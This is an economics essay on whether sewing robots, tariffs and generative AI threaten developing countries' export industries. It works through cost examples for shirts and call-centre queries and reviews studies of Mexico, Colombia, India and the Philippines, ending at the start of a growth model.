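The left side is the cost of sewing a shirt by hand abroad and delivering it, where w is the hourly cost of a worker, h the hours of work per shirt, s the cost of shipping, t the tariff rate, v the value on which customs charges the tariff, and d the cost of delay. Delay adds to the cost because a shirt that spends weeks at sea ties up money and may arrive after the fashion has passed. The right side is the cost of sewing the shirt in an automated American factory, where m is the cost of automation per shirt, w′ the hourly cost of an American worker, and h′ the hours of work per shirt that the robots still leave. Both sides leave out fabric and other costs that are the same in both places.

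In October 2026 Aitu, a subsidiary of the sewing-machine maker Jack Technology, launched a humanoid sewing robot called Aini at 308,000 yuan, or about 46,000 dollars. Yi (2026), in *被“00后”抛弃的流水线，正在押注机器人*, reports Aitu's figures for a Chinese shirt line at the clothing manufacturer Sunrise Group. Seven robots, working with automatic cutting and delivery equipment, reduced the crew from 40 workers to 12, and the line can make 1,000 plain shirts in a 20-hour day. If 40 and 12 are the numbers of workers on the line at any one time, a shirt takes 48 minutes of labour without the robots and about 14 minutes with them.

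The other figures are illustrative. A worker costs $1.50 an hour abroad and $25 in the United States. The robots cost 36 cents a shirt if they last three years, and other equipment, maintenance and technicians bring the total cost of automation to a dollar a shirt. Shipping costs 30 cents, delay costs 50 cents, and the tariff is 15 per cent of a customs value of $8.

| Dollars per shirt | Sewn by hand abroad | American line with 12 workers | American line with 5 workers |
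|---|---|---|---|
| Labour | 1.20 | 6.00 | 2.50 |
| Automation | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Shipping | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Delay | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Tariff | 1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 3.20 | 7.00 | 3.50 |

With 12 workers, the American shirt costs $3.80 more than the foreign one. Even if the robots were free, it would still cost more, because the remaining workers alone cost $6 a shirt. The tariff would have to rise from 15 per cent to more than 62 per cent to close the gap.

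If better robots cut the crew to five, the gap shrinks to 30 cents, and small changes can determine where the factory goes. An extra tariff of 12.5 per cent adds a dollar to the foreign shirt, which then costs $4.20 against $3.50 for the American one. Halving the cost of automation would also make the American shirt cheaper, at $3.00 against $3.20 without the tariff. The tariff helps less if the American factory imports its fabric. It would pay 62.5 cents in extra tariff on $5 of fabric, which leaves an advantage of only 7.5 cents.

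### Foreign factories can buy robots too

The foreign factory can also install the cheaper robots. With five workers and automation at 50 cents a shirt, it would deliver a shirt for $2.65, against $3.00 for the American factory, so production would stay abroad. The American factory would be cheaper only if automation cost the foreign factory more than 85 cents a shirt, which is 70 per cent more than the American factory pays.

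A difference that large is possible. *Robots and Reshoring* (Faber, 2020) cites an estimate that installing and maintaining a robot adds 40 to 150 per cent to its purchase price, and suggests that the specialists who do this are easier to find in the United States than in Mexico. *AI and the future of industry* (Labrunie, Fan and Leal-Ayala, 2026) lists other obstacles for factories in developing countries, including unstable electricity, shortages of skilled staff and limited finance for smaller firms.

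In the example, today's robots save 34 minutes of labour per shirt at a cost of one dollar, so they save money wherever a worker costs more than about $1.80 an hour. Garment factories in middle-income countries would therefore install them long before any factory moved to Ohio. Zhu, He and Xu (2026) report in *巧手机器人齐上阵 智能缝制提质增效* that Aitu already exports its robots to Vietnam, Thailand and Uzbekistan.

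A country can lose factory jobs this way while keeping its factories. According to the blog Under Development, Bangladesh's garment exports tripled between 2010 and 2024 while the industry's employment stayed flat. Higher prices and better products must explain part of that rise, but machines simpler than Aini had already reduced the labor needed to make each garment.

Robots could also keep work in China that would otherwise go to poorer countries. Yi reports that Chinese clothing firms are short of 20 to 30 per cent of the workers they need, and rising wages have been pushing orders towards South-East Asia. In *时装厂来了机器人裁缝* (Ye, 2026), Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, says the company is building robots partly to prevent this loss of manufacturing. If Zhang succeeds, Ethiopia may miss out on factories that might otherwise have moved there from Zhejiang.

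The sportswear company Adidas tried moving some shoe production to Germany and the United States. Its two "Speedfactories", in Ansbach and Atlanta, were meant to make 500,000 pairs of shoes a year with about 160 workers each, compared with more than 1,000 in a typical factory abroad. Faber cites them as an example of reshoring. But in 2019 Adidas announced that it would close both and use the technology at its suppliers in Asia.

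### What robots could do by late 2026

Robots are best at handling rigid parts. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. The robot ran DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 models, which can control robots in many different jobs. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that another robot, the G2, completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error at an electronics manufacturer. On a seat-belt line, the G2 cut the time to thread a hole from about 18 seconds to as little as 12.9.

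Cloth is harder for robots to handle because it slips, stretches and wrinkles. In 2016 the American company Sewbo solved this by stiffening the fabric before a robot sewed a T-shirt and softening it afterwards. Aitu instead trained an AI model on about 100,000 hours of sewing data and gave its robots cameras and touch sensors. In tests at the manufacturer Chenfeng, the robots worked on collars, cuffs, pockets, buttonholes and buttons, and succeeded 90 to 96 per cent of the time. If each step succeeded that often, between 59 and 82 per cent of shirts would get through all five without human help.

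The robots worked at 40 to 96 per cent of human speed, depending on the step. They struggle with mesh, hems and three-dimensional seams, and a robot trained to sew shirts may need new training for trousers. Fashion factories change styles constantly, so the time lost to retraining can cancel the savings. A robot can work through the night, and Zhang says it replaces two or three workers a day. But the clothing company Peacebird measured robots at 50 to 70 per cent of human speed, and at that rate 24 hours of work equals only 1.5 to 2.1 eight-hour shifts.

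Simple steps such as cuffs and collars make up more than 70 per cent of garment work, according to Ye, so robots limited to those steps could still eliminate many jobs. Lou Lingtong, Aitu's general manager, told Xinhua that robots still can't run a whole production flow without people. He expects factories to start using them for several coordinated tasks on a larger scale between 2028 and 2030. Zhang expects machines to do most garment work unaided in about ten years. Both men sell the robots, and Jack Technology has warned investors that the robots bring in very little revenue and that large-scale use is uncertain.

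Aitu's new factory should be able to make 10,000 robots a year once it opens a second production line in 2027. The Sunrise line had four fewer worker positions for each robot. At that rate, a year's output would replace 40,000 positions, or about 100,000 people if they work in shifts. Bangladesh alone has around 4 million garment workers.

Goldberg and Ruta report that robots could technically replace 64 per cent of jobs across the textile industry, but the industry uses only 0.35 robots per million hours of work, compared with 10.8 in car making. If each person works 2,000 hours a year, that is one robot for every 1,400 textile workers and one for every 46 car workers. The 64 per cent figure leaves out cost, which is the main obstacle in the shirt example.

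### Jobs lost in Mexico and Colombia

Economists have studied what happened abroad when rich countries installed earlier industrial robots, mostly in car and electronics factories. These robots repeat programmed movements and adapt to new tasks less easily than the newest models, so the findings are better evidence of how robots affect trade than of how fast the newest ones will spread.

Faber compared 1,805 local labour markets in Mexico between 1990 and 2015. An area counted as exposed to American robots if, in 1990, many of its people worked in export factories in industries where American firms later installed many robots and relied heavily on Mexican imports. American firms might have bought robots because of conditions in Mexico, so Faber predicted their robot use from robot use in other countries.

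In a Mexican area with average exposure to American robots, the share of working-age people with jobs grew by 0.43 percentage points less over the 25 years than it would have without those robots. Mexico has 62 million people of working age, so that comes to about 270,000 fewer jobs, or slightly more than one for each robot installed in the United States. The whole effect came after 2000, when robots became more common, and it was strongest among machine operators with little education. Mexican exports and the number of export factories also fell. The estimate includes factories that never moved to Mexico as well as those that left, but not the jobs that lower prices may have supported elsewhere in the country.

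*Does Automation in Rich Countries Hurt Developing Ones?* (Artuc, Christiaensen and Winkler, 2019) found a smaller effect in Mexico between 2004 and 2014. One more robot per thousand American workers lowered the growth of exports per worker to the United States by 6.7 per cent. The actual increase was about half a robot per thousand, which implies a loss of a little over 3 per cent. The paper found no effect on wage employment overall. Its results may differ from Faber's partly because it used data from 2000 and 2004 on which industries each area specialised in, after robots had begun to change trade, while Faber used the pattern before robots arrived.

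Colombia is a useful test because it had only 124 industrial robots in 2016, so the effects of American robots are easy to separate from those of local ones. In *U.S. Robots and their Impacts in the Tropics*, Kugler and colleagues (2021) followed workers through social security records from 2011 to 2016. Where American industries had installed more robots, Colombians in the same industries lost jobs and pay. Women, older workers and employees of small firms lost the most, and losses were larger in areas that had exported more to the United States. But Kugler and colleagues found no significant effect on local labour markets as a whole. The exposed industries employ few people, and other firms may have gained from cheaper American inputs. Social security records also leave out informal workers, so some people who lost formal jobs may have kept working informally for less pay.

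Reshoring can bring few jobs. For example, Group Phoenix, which makes food packaging, moved 145 jobs from Colombia to Virginia in 2016 and invested $48.7 million there, or about $336,000 per job.

### When robots lead firms to buy more abroad

Robots can also increase imports from poorer countries because they let firms grow. Suppose a Spanish carmaker buys 1,000 sewn seat covers a month from Morocco. Welding robots lower its costs, so it sells 20 per cent more cars and needs 1,200 covers. Morocco gains unless robots also sew the covers. If they took over a third of the sewing, the order would fall to 800.

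Bastos, Artuc and Rijkers (2020), in *Robots, Tasks, and Trade*, found this scale effect across countries and industries over two decades. When robot density in a rich country's industry rose by 10 per cent, its imports from less developed countries in the same industry rose by 6.1 per cent, mainly because it bought more parts, and its exports to those countries rose by 11.8 per cent.

The effect on poor countries' net foreign currency earnings depends on how much they already sold to the industry and bought from it. If they had sold it $100 of goods and bought $100 from it, their trade balance would worsen by $5.70. If they had sold $200 and bought $50, it would improve by $6.30. Countries that mainly export parts and finished goods to rich countries should therefore gain, while those that mainly buy the industry's products would find it harder to pay for them.

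In *Automation, trade and multinational activity*, Stapleton and Webb (2021) studied Spanish manufacturers from 1990 to 2016. They used the text of robot patents to identify which tasks robots had become able to do, then compared firms that did more of those tasks with firms that did fewer. Firms that adopted robots imported more from lower-income countries and opened more subsidiaries there.

The effect of adopting robots depended on whether a firm had already moved production abroad. Moving production abroad has fixed costs, such as finding suppliers and setting up a subsidiary. Firms that had not yet gone abroad grew after adopting robots, could afford those costs, and started buying from lower-income countries. Firms that already bought heavily from those countries did not buy less after adopting robots, but a smaller share of their imports came from there.

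The order in which companies moved work abroad and adopted robots helps explain why the Spanish and Mexican results differ. American companies had sent assembly work to Mexico long before robots became common, so the robots replaced work that Mexicans were already doing. Many Spanish firms installed robots before sending work abroad. Faber also notes that the rise in imports found across countries disappears in data for the United States alone.

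The studies also measure different things. Stapleton and Webb follow firms that adopted robots, so they can miss sales that these firms took from competitors. In their data, firms without robots bought a larger share of their imports from poorer countries, so those countries lose orders when firms without robots shrink. Faber's local job figures include such losses but leave out gains elsewhere in Mexico. The evidence suggests that the countries most at risk are those that already do routine assembly for firms in a rich neighbour, but it does not support a general prediction that robots will bring factories back to rich countries.

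### Tariffs arrive before the robots

President Trump imposed a temporary 10 per cent tariff on imports from around the world after losing a case at the Supreme Court, according to WTOP News' *Trump imposes double-digit tariffs on dozens of countries* (2026). When it expired on 24 July 2026, the administration replaced it with tariffs of 10 and 12.5 per cent on goods from 60 trading partners, including the European Union. It accused them of failing to enforce bans on forced labour, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Trump to impose new global tariffs* (2026).

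More tariffs may follow. In November the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR, 2026) ruled that 14 economies had harmed American commerce by building too much manufacturing capacity. Lawler (2026) reports in *Apparel and textiles targeted in latest US tariffs* that the USTR proposed tariffs of up to 20 per cent on these economies, with clothing and textiles among the targets.

If both tariffs applied in full to the shirt in the example, they would raise its cost by $2.60 to $5.80, still $1.20 less than a shirt from the American line with 12 workers. Tariffs this high would therefore not move production of the shirt back to the United States with today's robots, but they would raise its price for Americans, who would buy fewer. The foreign factory could not absorb much of the tariff, since it pays only $1.20 in wages per shirt.

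Small differences between countries' tariffs can also move orders from one poor country to another. CBS News' *Here are the new tariff rates on 60 countries* (2026) lists the July rates by country. A tariff of 12.5 per cent instead of 10 adds 20 cents to the cost of a shirt, as much as cutting the foreign worker's wage from $1.50 an hour to $1.25 would save.

Goldberg and Ruta think such policies, and the rivalry between the United States and China behind many of them, threaten developing countries more immediately than automation does. China's share of American imports fell by 8 percentage points between 2017 and 2023. Vietnam and Mexico gained some of those sales, but the countries that benefited already had well-connected factories, and Goldberg and Ruta expect the newer American tariffs to limit further gains. The EU's charge on the carbon emissions of some imports is another barrier,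 and it will fall most heavily on countries such as Zimbabwe, Mozambique, Egypt and Cameroon.

Automation and trade policy can reinforce each other. Goldberg and Ruta report that studies find reshoring especially where firms both automate and worry about the risks of distant suppliers. Repeated tariff changes add to those worries and give companies another reason to pay slightly more for a factory at home.

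### The boom in AI hardware

AI has also created a large new export market for chips, servers and data centre parts. Furman's estimates imply that the American buildout adds about 330 billion dollars a year to imports, compared with the earlier trend. That is about a sixth of the central estimate of the demand gap.

Much of this money goes to Taiwan and South Korea, advanced economies that make many of the most valuable chips. Malaysia, Thailand, Vietnam and Mexico also supply parts or assemble equipment, but imported chips can account for most of a server's price, so assembling servers adds little value.

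Hardware exports also provide far fewer jobs per dollar than clothing exports. At 48 minutes a shirt, $1 million of $8 shirts takes 100,000 hours of sewing, or about 50 full-time jobs for a year. If a server sells for $40,000 and a worker spends two eight-hour days assembling and testing it, $1 million of servers takes 400 hours, a fifth of one job. A server factory may pay better wages, but it can't employ a large rural population as clothing factories did.

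The market also has few customers. The IMF found in October 2026 that the United States and China accounted for more than three quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment (Fortune, *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns*, 2026). Its forecast assumes that the boom will moderate.

The IMF also found that 32 countries account for 95 per cent of world growth, down from 54 in April. A few very large economies always produce much of the world's growth, so the fall is more informative than the number. AI is only one cause of the fall. The war with Iran raised energy prices, and the IMF expects growth in emerging and developing economies to slow from 4.5 per cent in 2025 to 3.7 per cent in 2026. It expects the worst-performing region, the Middle East and Central Asia, to shrink in 2026. AI exports have helped some developing countries elsewhere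 to keep growing, but most poor countries haven't shared in this trade.

### Has the path closed?

The FII Institute argues that AI and advanced robots are closing off labour-intensive manufacturing as a path to development, because smart factories greatly reduce the advantage of low wages. It expects the damage to existing jobs to vary, since manufacturing employs 22 per cent of workers in Vietnam and about 16 per cent in Mexico and Thailand, but only 7.4 per cent in sub-Saharan Africa. Most African countries would therefore lose few existing jobs, but would lose the chance to create many more. The institute calls its essay a sketch that still needs modelling and country studies, and it bases its claim about factories on how the technology should affect costs.

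Evidence from 2026 does not show that developing countries have already lost the chance to grow by exporting manufactured goods. A few factories are testing sewing robots, which still need people beside them. In clothing, the savings from low wages still exceed the cost of shipping and tariffs. Goldberg and Ruta describe the effects of automation so far as limited, uneven and gradual, whereas a government can impose a tariff overnight. They also doubt that countries can repeat the rapid export-led growth of the past, because access to rich markets and foreign technology is shrinking.

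Robots could still discourage investment in new factories well before they can sew a whole shirt. An investor who builds a garment factory in Ethiopia in 2027 might need ten or fifteen years of orders to make it worthwhile. If Zhang is right that machines will do most garment work by about 2036, cheap labour would lose much of its value before the factory had paid for itself. The investor might build a smaller factory, or buy robots from the start and hire fewer people.

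## Can developing countries still export office work?

Some developing countries have built part of their middle class on office work instead of factory work. A bank in Ohio can pay someone in Manila to answer its phones, or someone in Bengaluru to maintain its software, without paying for shipping or tariffs. Generative AI works with text, speech and code, as these workers do, so it could replace them sooner than robots replace seamstresses. According to the latest figures, the Indian and Philippine outsourcing industries are still adding jobs, but more slowly than a few years ago.

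### What India, the Philippines and Kenya sell

Bjurman Bergman and Wang (2025) write in the World Bank study *Co-worker, Coach, or Competitor?* that companies in rich countries began buying office services from abroad on a large scale in the early 2000s. They put worldwide outsourcing revenue at more than 700 billion dollars. About two thirds of developing countries' digital service exports go to high-income countries.

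| | India | Philippines |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, billion dollars | 315 (year to March 2026) | 40 (2025) |
| Jobs, million | 5.95 | 1.9 |
| Share of national employment, per cent | About 1 | About 4 |
| Jobs added in the latest year | 135,000 | 80,000 |

India's revenue is an estimate by Nasscom, the industry's trade association, in *India's tech industry continues to redefine AI-led transformation, efficiency and skilling* (2026), and the job figures come from Dataquest's *Nasscom outlook*. India's tech industry earned 246 billion dollars from exports, more than a quarter of the country's total. Under Development reports the Philippine revenue and jobs, and puts the industry at over 8 per cent of GDP. Philippine exports of digital services rose from 4.2 billion dollars in 2005 to 29.4 billion in 2023, according to Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines' global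 success* (2025). The 2023 figure was more than a quarter of the country's exports.

India and the Philippines sell different services. India earns 149 billion dollars from IT services, 63 billion from engineering and research, and 59 billion from business process work such as call centres, payroll and insurance claims. In the Philippines, 1.6 million of the industry's 1.82 million workers were in contact centres, according to a Manila Bulletin article (2025, copy on Magzter). Chatbots are therefore the main threat to the Philippines, while AI coding tools matter more to India.

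Other countries have tried to follow them. AI Frontiers reports that Kenya is preparing a national outsourcing policy meant to bring a million jobs in five years, and that Rwanda has invested in internet infrastructure to attract foreign firms. African companies also label AI training data and remove harmful posts from social media. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) finds that these companies mainly serve North American and European clients. Some of the companies hire graduates in unrelated subjects, which suggests that clients come more for low wages than for particular skills.

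AI Frontiers estimates that this kind of remote work pays two to four times as much as factory work. Suppose a call-centre agent in Manila earns 7,000 dollars a year. With the domestic multiplier of 1.5 used earlier for lost export income, the agent's spending adds 3,500 dollars to the incomes of landlords, jeepney drivers and canteen cooks. That would support one more person at half an agent's wage, or 1.9 million people across the industry, though many of them would otherwise have found other work.

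### What it costs to answer a query

AI can shrink this trade by doing tasks outright, because the client then has no reason to care that a worker in Manila is cheaper than one in Ohio. It can also expand the trade by helping the worker in Manila work faster, which makes the service cheaper and may lead clients to order more of it.

Customer service is a convenient example because companies already pay per query answered. Suppose that simple queries, such as a lost password, take a human agent 8 minutes, and hard ones, such as a disputed payment, take 20. An agent costs 30 dollars an hour in a rich country and 12 dollars offshore, including managers and office space. An AI assistant costs 5 cents a query and lets the agent resolve 15 per cent more queries an hour. An AI system working alone costs a dollar for each query it resolves, close to the 99 cents that the software company Intercom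 has charged for its AI agent.

| Dollars per resolved query | Simple query | Hard query |
|---|---|---|
| Agent in a rich country | 4.00 | 10.00 |
| Offshore agent | 1.60 | 4.00 |
| Offshore agent with AI | 1.44 | 3.53 |
| AI alone | 1.00 | Can't resolve it |

AI alone is the cheapest way to answer simple queries, but it saves 3 dollars a query for a company that answers them in Ohio and only 44 cents for one that uses agents in Manila. If connecting the system to a company's accounts and keeping it up to date costs 200,000 dollars a year, the Ohio company needs about 67,000 simple queries a year to recover the money. The company using Manila needs about 450,000, so companies with fewer would keep their offshore agents.

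Mistakes can also cancel the saving. If the AI gives a wrong answer to two more customers in every hundred than a human agent would, and each mistake costs 25 dollars in refunds and lost business, the company loses 50 cents a query, more than the 44 cents it saved.

This protection weakens as AI gets cheaper. To match AI at $1 a query, an offshore agent with an AI assistant would have to cost no more than about $8.20 an hour, instead of $12. At 50 cents a query, the agent would have to cost less than $4 an hour. *Under Development* estimates that the cost of running AI at a fixed level of ability falls 10- to 50-fold a year. The price of a resolved query should fall more slowly, because it also covers the supplier's software, support staff and profit.

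### How much more work would keep the jobs?

If an offshore centre receives two simple queries for every hard one, the two simple queries might together take an agent 16 minutes and the hard one 20. If AI answers all the simple ones, it resolves two thirds of the queries but removes only 44 per cent of the agents' work.

| | Agents needed for the same queries | Average cost per query, dollars | Growth in queries needed to keep 100 agents |
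|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 100 | 2.40 | None |
| AI helps agents with all queries | 87 | 2.14 | 15 per cent |
| AI answers simple queries and helps agents with hard ones | 48 | 1.84 | 107 per cent |

In the last case, a 23 per cent fall in price would have to more than double the number of queries. That is unlikely, because people contact their bank when something goes wrong, however little the call costs the bank. Demand for software is more likely to grow as prices fall. A hospital that could not afford a new booking system at a million dollars might order one at half the price.

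Growth from other causes could make up the difference if the change is slow. If AI took over the simple queries over ten years, the total number of queries would have to grow by about 7.5 per cent a year to do so. The Philippines' exports of digital services grew by about 11 per cent a year between 2005 and 2023, although this figure is for revenue, so it includes price rises.

Offshore centres could also take over work that rich-country companies still do at home. Suppose those companies answer as many queries at home as they send offshore, and then move all the hard ones to Manila to save $6.47 each. The offshore centre's hard queries would double and it would need 97 agents, almost as many as before, but the agents in Ohio would lose their jobs. Some companies, however, keep hard queries at home because of language, privacy rules or the risk of upsetting valuable customers, and a lower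 offshore price would not remove those reasons.

### Inside the call centre

The 15 per cent gain in the example comes from a study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond of about 5,000 customer-support agents at a large software company. An AI assistant read the agents' chats with customers and suggested replies. The company introduced it in stages, so the economists could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026) cites the result as evidence for the Philippines, where most of the agents worked.

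*Under Development* reports that an AI assistant raised the output of the newest call-centre agents by 34 per cent and made little difference to the most skilled. This could help a new hub such as Kenya, where few people have years of call-centre experience. It also makes experience less valuable, so a centre in Manila would have less reason to pay its best agents more. The result does not show what happens to the number of jobs, because that also depends on how many queries clients send.

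The Swedish payments company Klarna has tested AI that handles customer service chats alone. In February 2024 it announced that its assistant, built with OpenAI, had handled 2.3 million chats in its first month, two thirds of the total. It said the assistant did the work of 700 full-time agents and would raise profits by $40 million that year. Under Development reports that after the announcement, the world's largest call-centre company lost over a quarter of its market value in one morning.

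Klarna's estimate of 40 million dollars comes to about 57,000 dollars for each of the 700 agents. The offshore agent in the example costs about 24,000 dollars a year, so doing without 700 of them would have saved about 17 million dollars, before paying for the AI. Either many of the agents Klarna no longer needed worked in richer countries, or its estimate included other gains.

Klarna later reversed part of the policy. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that focusing on cost had lowered service quality, and the company started hiring people again so that customers could always reach a person. It wanted students and people in rural areas who would work from home. Klarna kept the assistant, which it said late in 2025 was doing the work of about 850 agents. The case supports the division in the example, with AI taking most simple queries and people taking the rest.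 Outsourcing companies can take little comfort from it, because Klarna does not have to send the remaining queries to Manila.

### Fewer jobs for beginners

Most of the change so far has been in hiring. India's top IT firms hired around 600,000 new graduates in the year to March 2022 and around 120,000 in the year to March 2025, according to Under Development. Some of that fall followed a pandemic hiring boom. The share of the industry's workers under 30 fell from 60 to 51 per cent in three years. The Philippine industry added 135,000 jobs in 2023, 120,000 in 2024 and 80,000 in 2025.

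Revenue in India's IT industry grew by 6.1 per cent in the year to March 2026 and headcount by 2.3 per cent, so revenue per worker rose by about 3.7 per cent. Part of that rise is due to inflation, and part to growth in products such as hardware that need fewer people. Business Standard's *IT services to cross 300 bn milestone in revenue for FY26* describes headcount growth as softening. Tata Consultancy Services, the largest Indian IT company, had revenue of about 30 billion dollars in the year to March 2025 and roughly 608,000 staff. In July 2025 it announced about 12,000 job cuts, mainly among middle and senior managers, which it attributed to mismatched skills and not to AI.

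The best evidence that AI itself reduces hiring comes from Raymond and Dillon (2026), in *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand*. They studied 5,414 multinationals that already used GitHub, Microsoft's service for storing and managing software code, when Microsoft began selling them GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, in January 2023. Firms were more likely to buy Copilot when their GitHub contracts came up for review. They had set the review dates before Copilot existed, so Raymond and Dillon could compare firms with early reviews to similar firms with later ones.

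Technical hiring was 7.6 per cent lower a year after a review. The review led only about a fifth of firms to adopt Copilot sooner, so Raymond and Dillon estimate that adoption cut hiring at those firms by 29 per cent, from about 55 people a quarter to 39. The firms did not lay off more people. Hiring of junior software engineers fell by about 40 per cent, while hiring of experienced ones held steady.

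Raymond and Dillon also tested whether AI encouraged firms to hire in India, where they already had large engineering offices. It could have, because an assistant that explains a company's code would help a new engineer in Hyderabad whose colleagues in California are asleep. They found no shift towards India, and hiring there seemed to slow slightly more than at head office. The study covers the firms' employees but not their contractors, so it leaves out most of the work that Tata Consultancy Services does. The data end in June 2025, before Anthropic and Cursor launched enterprise versions of their coding tools.

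Freelancers felt the effect earlier. A client can replace a freelancer from one week to the next, but a bank with a five-year outsourcing contract has to wait or renegotiate. *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), a study of Bangladeshi freelancers, cites research in which advertisements for writing and coding work on one large platform fell by 21 per cent relative to manual work within eight months of ChatGPT's release. Many Bangladeshi freelancers compete for clients in richer countries. Under Development reports that the hourly rates clients offered for translation on the platform Upwork fell by more than 20 per cent.

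This may be why studies of offshoring disagree. The World Bank cites one from 2021, before generative AI, in which AI led firms to send more services work to developing countries, and one from 2026 that found no measurable effect. According to the World Bank, *Automation without Borders* (Betai and Chen, 2026) found that AI was displacing cross-border outsourcing on online platforms. The World Bank also finds that job listings in South Asia have fallen by about 20 per cent in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Hiring fell more at firms with more business abroad, perhaps because multinationals can move automated tasks between countries more easily than local firms can.

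### A small share of jobs and a large share of exports

These losses barely show in national estimates. Generative AI puts 4.5 per cent of jobs at risk of automation in low- and middle-income countries and 14.2 per cent in high-income ones, according to the World Bank's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies in an era of weak growth* (2026). IANS's *AI offers lifeline to developing economies by accelerating growth* (2026) reports that AI could make another 16.2 per cent of jobs in developing countries substantially more productive, compared with 18.7 per cent in rich ones.

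To make such estimates, researchers score how much of each task in an occupation AI could do, then count the people in that occupation. They treat a job as at risk when AI could do most of its tasks, and as likely to become more productive when AI could do only some. The World Bank's estimate for developing countries is low because most people there farm, trade, build or cook. A 2024 paper by IMF staff gives much higher figures because it counts every job that AI could affect, including those it would improve. Its estimates are 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies, 40 per cent in emerging ones and 26 per cent in low-income countries.

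The scores measure what AI could do, without considering whether a firm would find it worth the money. They also treat occupations as fixed lists of tasks, although AI keeps improving and jobs change. Low- and middle-income countries may have more jobs at risk than high-income ones, even though those jobs are a smaller share of their total. If about 3 billion people work in low- and middle-income countries and 600 million in high-income ones, the World Bank's shares imply about 135 million jobs at risk in the first group and 85 million in the second.

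An average also leaves out where the jobs are and how much revenue they bring in. Suppose AI removed 30 per cent of the jobs and revenue in the Philippine outsourcing industry and affected nobody else. About 570,000 people, only 1.2 per cent of the country's workers, would lose their jobs. But the country would lose about 12 billion dollars a year, or 2.4 per cent of GDP, nearly all of it in foreign currency.

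In India, the same loss would eliminate 1.8 million jobs, about 0.3 per cent of Indian employment. Exports would fall by 74 billion dollars, nearly doubling a trade deficit of about 90 billion. The industry's workers also matter as customers. Oxford Economics counts fewer than 30 million middle-class households in India. If each of the industry's 5.95 million employees lived in a separate middle-class household, those households would make up at least a fifth of the total. AI could therefore take the jobs of some of the people in India most able to buy a foreign car.

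Rich countries would gain part of what India and the Philippines lost. When an American company stops paying a Manila agent $1.60 and pays an American AI supplier $1 instead, American imports fall by $1.60 and the company keeps 60 cents. The Philippines then has $1.60 less to spend on American goods or anything else.

In some countries, the people affected have few other jobs to turn to. The World Bank notes that parts of the Middle East have youth unemployment above 25 to 30 per cent, and that Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up to export services. In Kenya, industries such as IT, finance and professional services provided only 2 per cent of jobs but 19 per cent of growth between 2006 and 2019. Much of that work serves customers at home, and AI may affect it differently from exported work.

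### Decline or upgrading?

AI Frontiers expects AI to reduce developing countries' service exports sooner than their manufacturing exports, because companies can install software anywhere almost at once. It cites a forecast that business process outsourcing in India will lose perhaps half a million jobs over three years. Investors shared some of this worry in February 2026, when Indian IT shares lost about $44 billion in value, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India's Tech Sector To Expand 6% To $315 Billion in Fiscal 2026*. Yet India's wider tech industry added 135,000 jobs in the year to March 2026, and Tata Consultancy Services, Infosys and HCLTech told investors they expected better demand the following year.

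AI could let workers in poorer countries do harder work and reach more clients. *The Unexpected Consequences of GenAI for Globalization*, from the Japanese economic research institute RIETI, argues that the technology helps less skilled workers most and can overcome language barriers. A Vietnamese accountant with weak English could, for example, serve a German firm. The same software would also let firms in Hanoi compete with firms in Manila, where good English has been one of the main advantages. IESE Insight's *Will AI upend the offshoring of global knowledge work?* concludes that offshoring may reverse, depending on how generative AI develops.

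Exporting firms are fairly optimistic. Bjurman Bergman and Wang interviewed representatives of 40 exporters in the Philippines and Uzbekistan, along with 20 workers, and most described AI as a colleague or coach. The firms reported only modest job losses, mainly among junior and lower-skilled staff. Managers who sell outsourcing have an interest in saying this, but Bjurman Bergman and Wang also found that software firms can build AI tools and sell them to clients, while call centres often lack the engineers to do so.

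How clients pay will affect who benefits from AI. Suppose an Indian firm earns a million dollars from a project that takes 50,000 hours at 20 dollars an hour, and AI cuts the hours by 40 per cent. If the client pays by the hour, the firm's revenue falls to 600,000 dollars. If the client pays a fixed price, the firm keeps the million and makes more profit, until rivals offer the same result for less. Nasscom says the industry is redesigning jobs around outcomes, and estimates that its AI work earns 10 to 12 billion dollars a year, which is less than 4 per cent of its revenue.

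The strongest evidence that India is moving into more skilled office work is the growth of global capability centres, offices in which multinationals employ Indian staff directly for engineering, finance or research. Nasscom and the consultancy Zinnov counted more than 1,700 of them in 2024, with about 1.9 million employees and 64.6 billion dollars in revenue. Nasscom names these centres and engineering research as the industry's main sources of growth in 2026. Some of their work would otherwise have gone to Indian contractors, so not every job in a new centre is an extra job for India.

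Upgrading would not necessarily help the people who lose routine work. Dawn reports that a joint study by the International Labour Organization and the World Bank found that workers in jobs AI could automate are often already online, while many workers AI could help lack reliable internet access. Losses could therefore come before gains. India still has experienced engineers to hire because it trained many beginners in earlier years, but graduate hiring has fallen, so fewer people will gain that experience.

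This problem is harder for newer hubs. Call centres usually start new staff on simple queries, which AI can now answer for about a dollar each. A centre in Nairobi would instead have to persuade foreign clients to trust its new staff with disputed payments. The 34 per cent gain among new agents suggests that an AI assistant could help them learn, but those agents worked for a company with experienced staff whose methods the assistant could copy.

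## Does AI make developing countries richer or leave them further behind?

Bangladesh could sell fewer shirts and call centers in the Philippines could lose work, but both countries could still gain if AI made their farms, clinics and shops more productive. Their households' spending power depends on how these losses and gains add up across the whole economy. Some economists' models show AI making poor countries poorer outright, but most forecasts show them getting richer by less than rich countries do.

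### When a country's exports lose value

A government can tax the winners from a new technology and compensate the losers if both live in the same country. Korinek and Stiglitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Globalization, and Strategies for Economic Development* that AI could leave whole countries worse off while the winners live abroad, where the losers' governments can't tax them.

In their simplest model, a developing country exports N units of natural resources. Rich countries combine these with L units of skilled labour to make consumer goods, so world output is

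Y = L^γ N^(1−γ)

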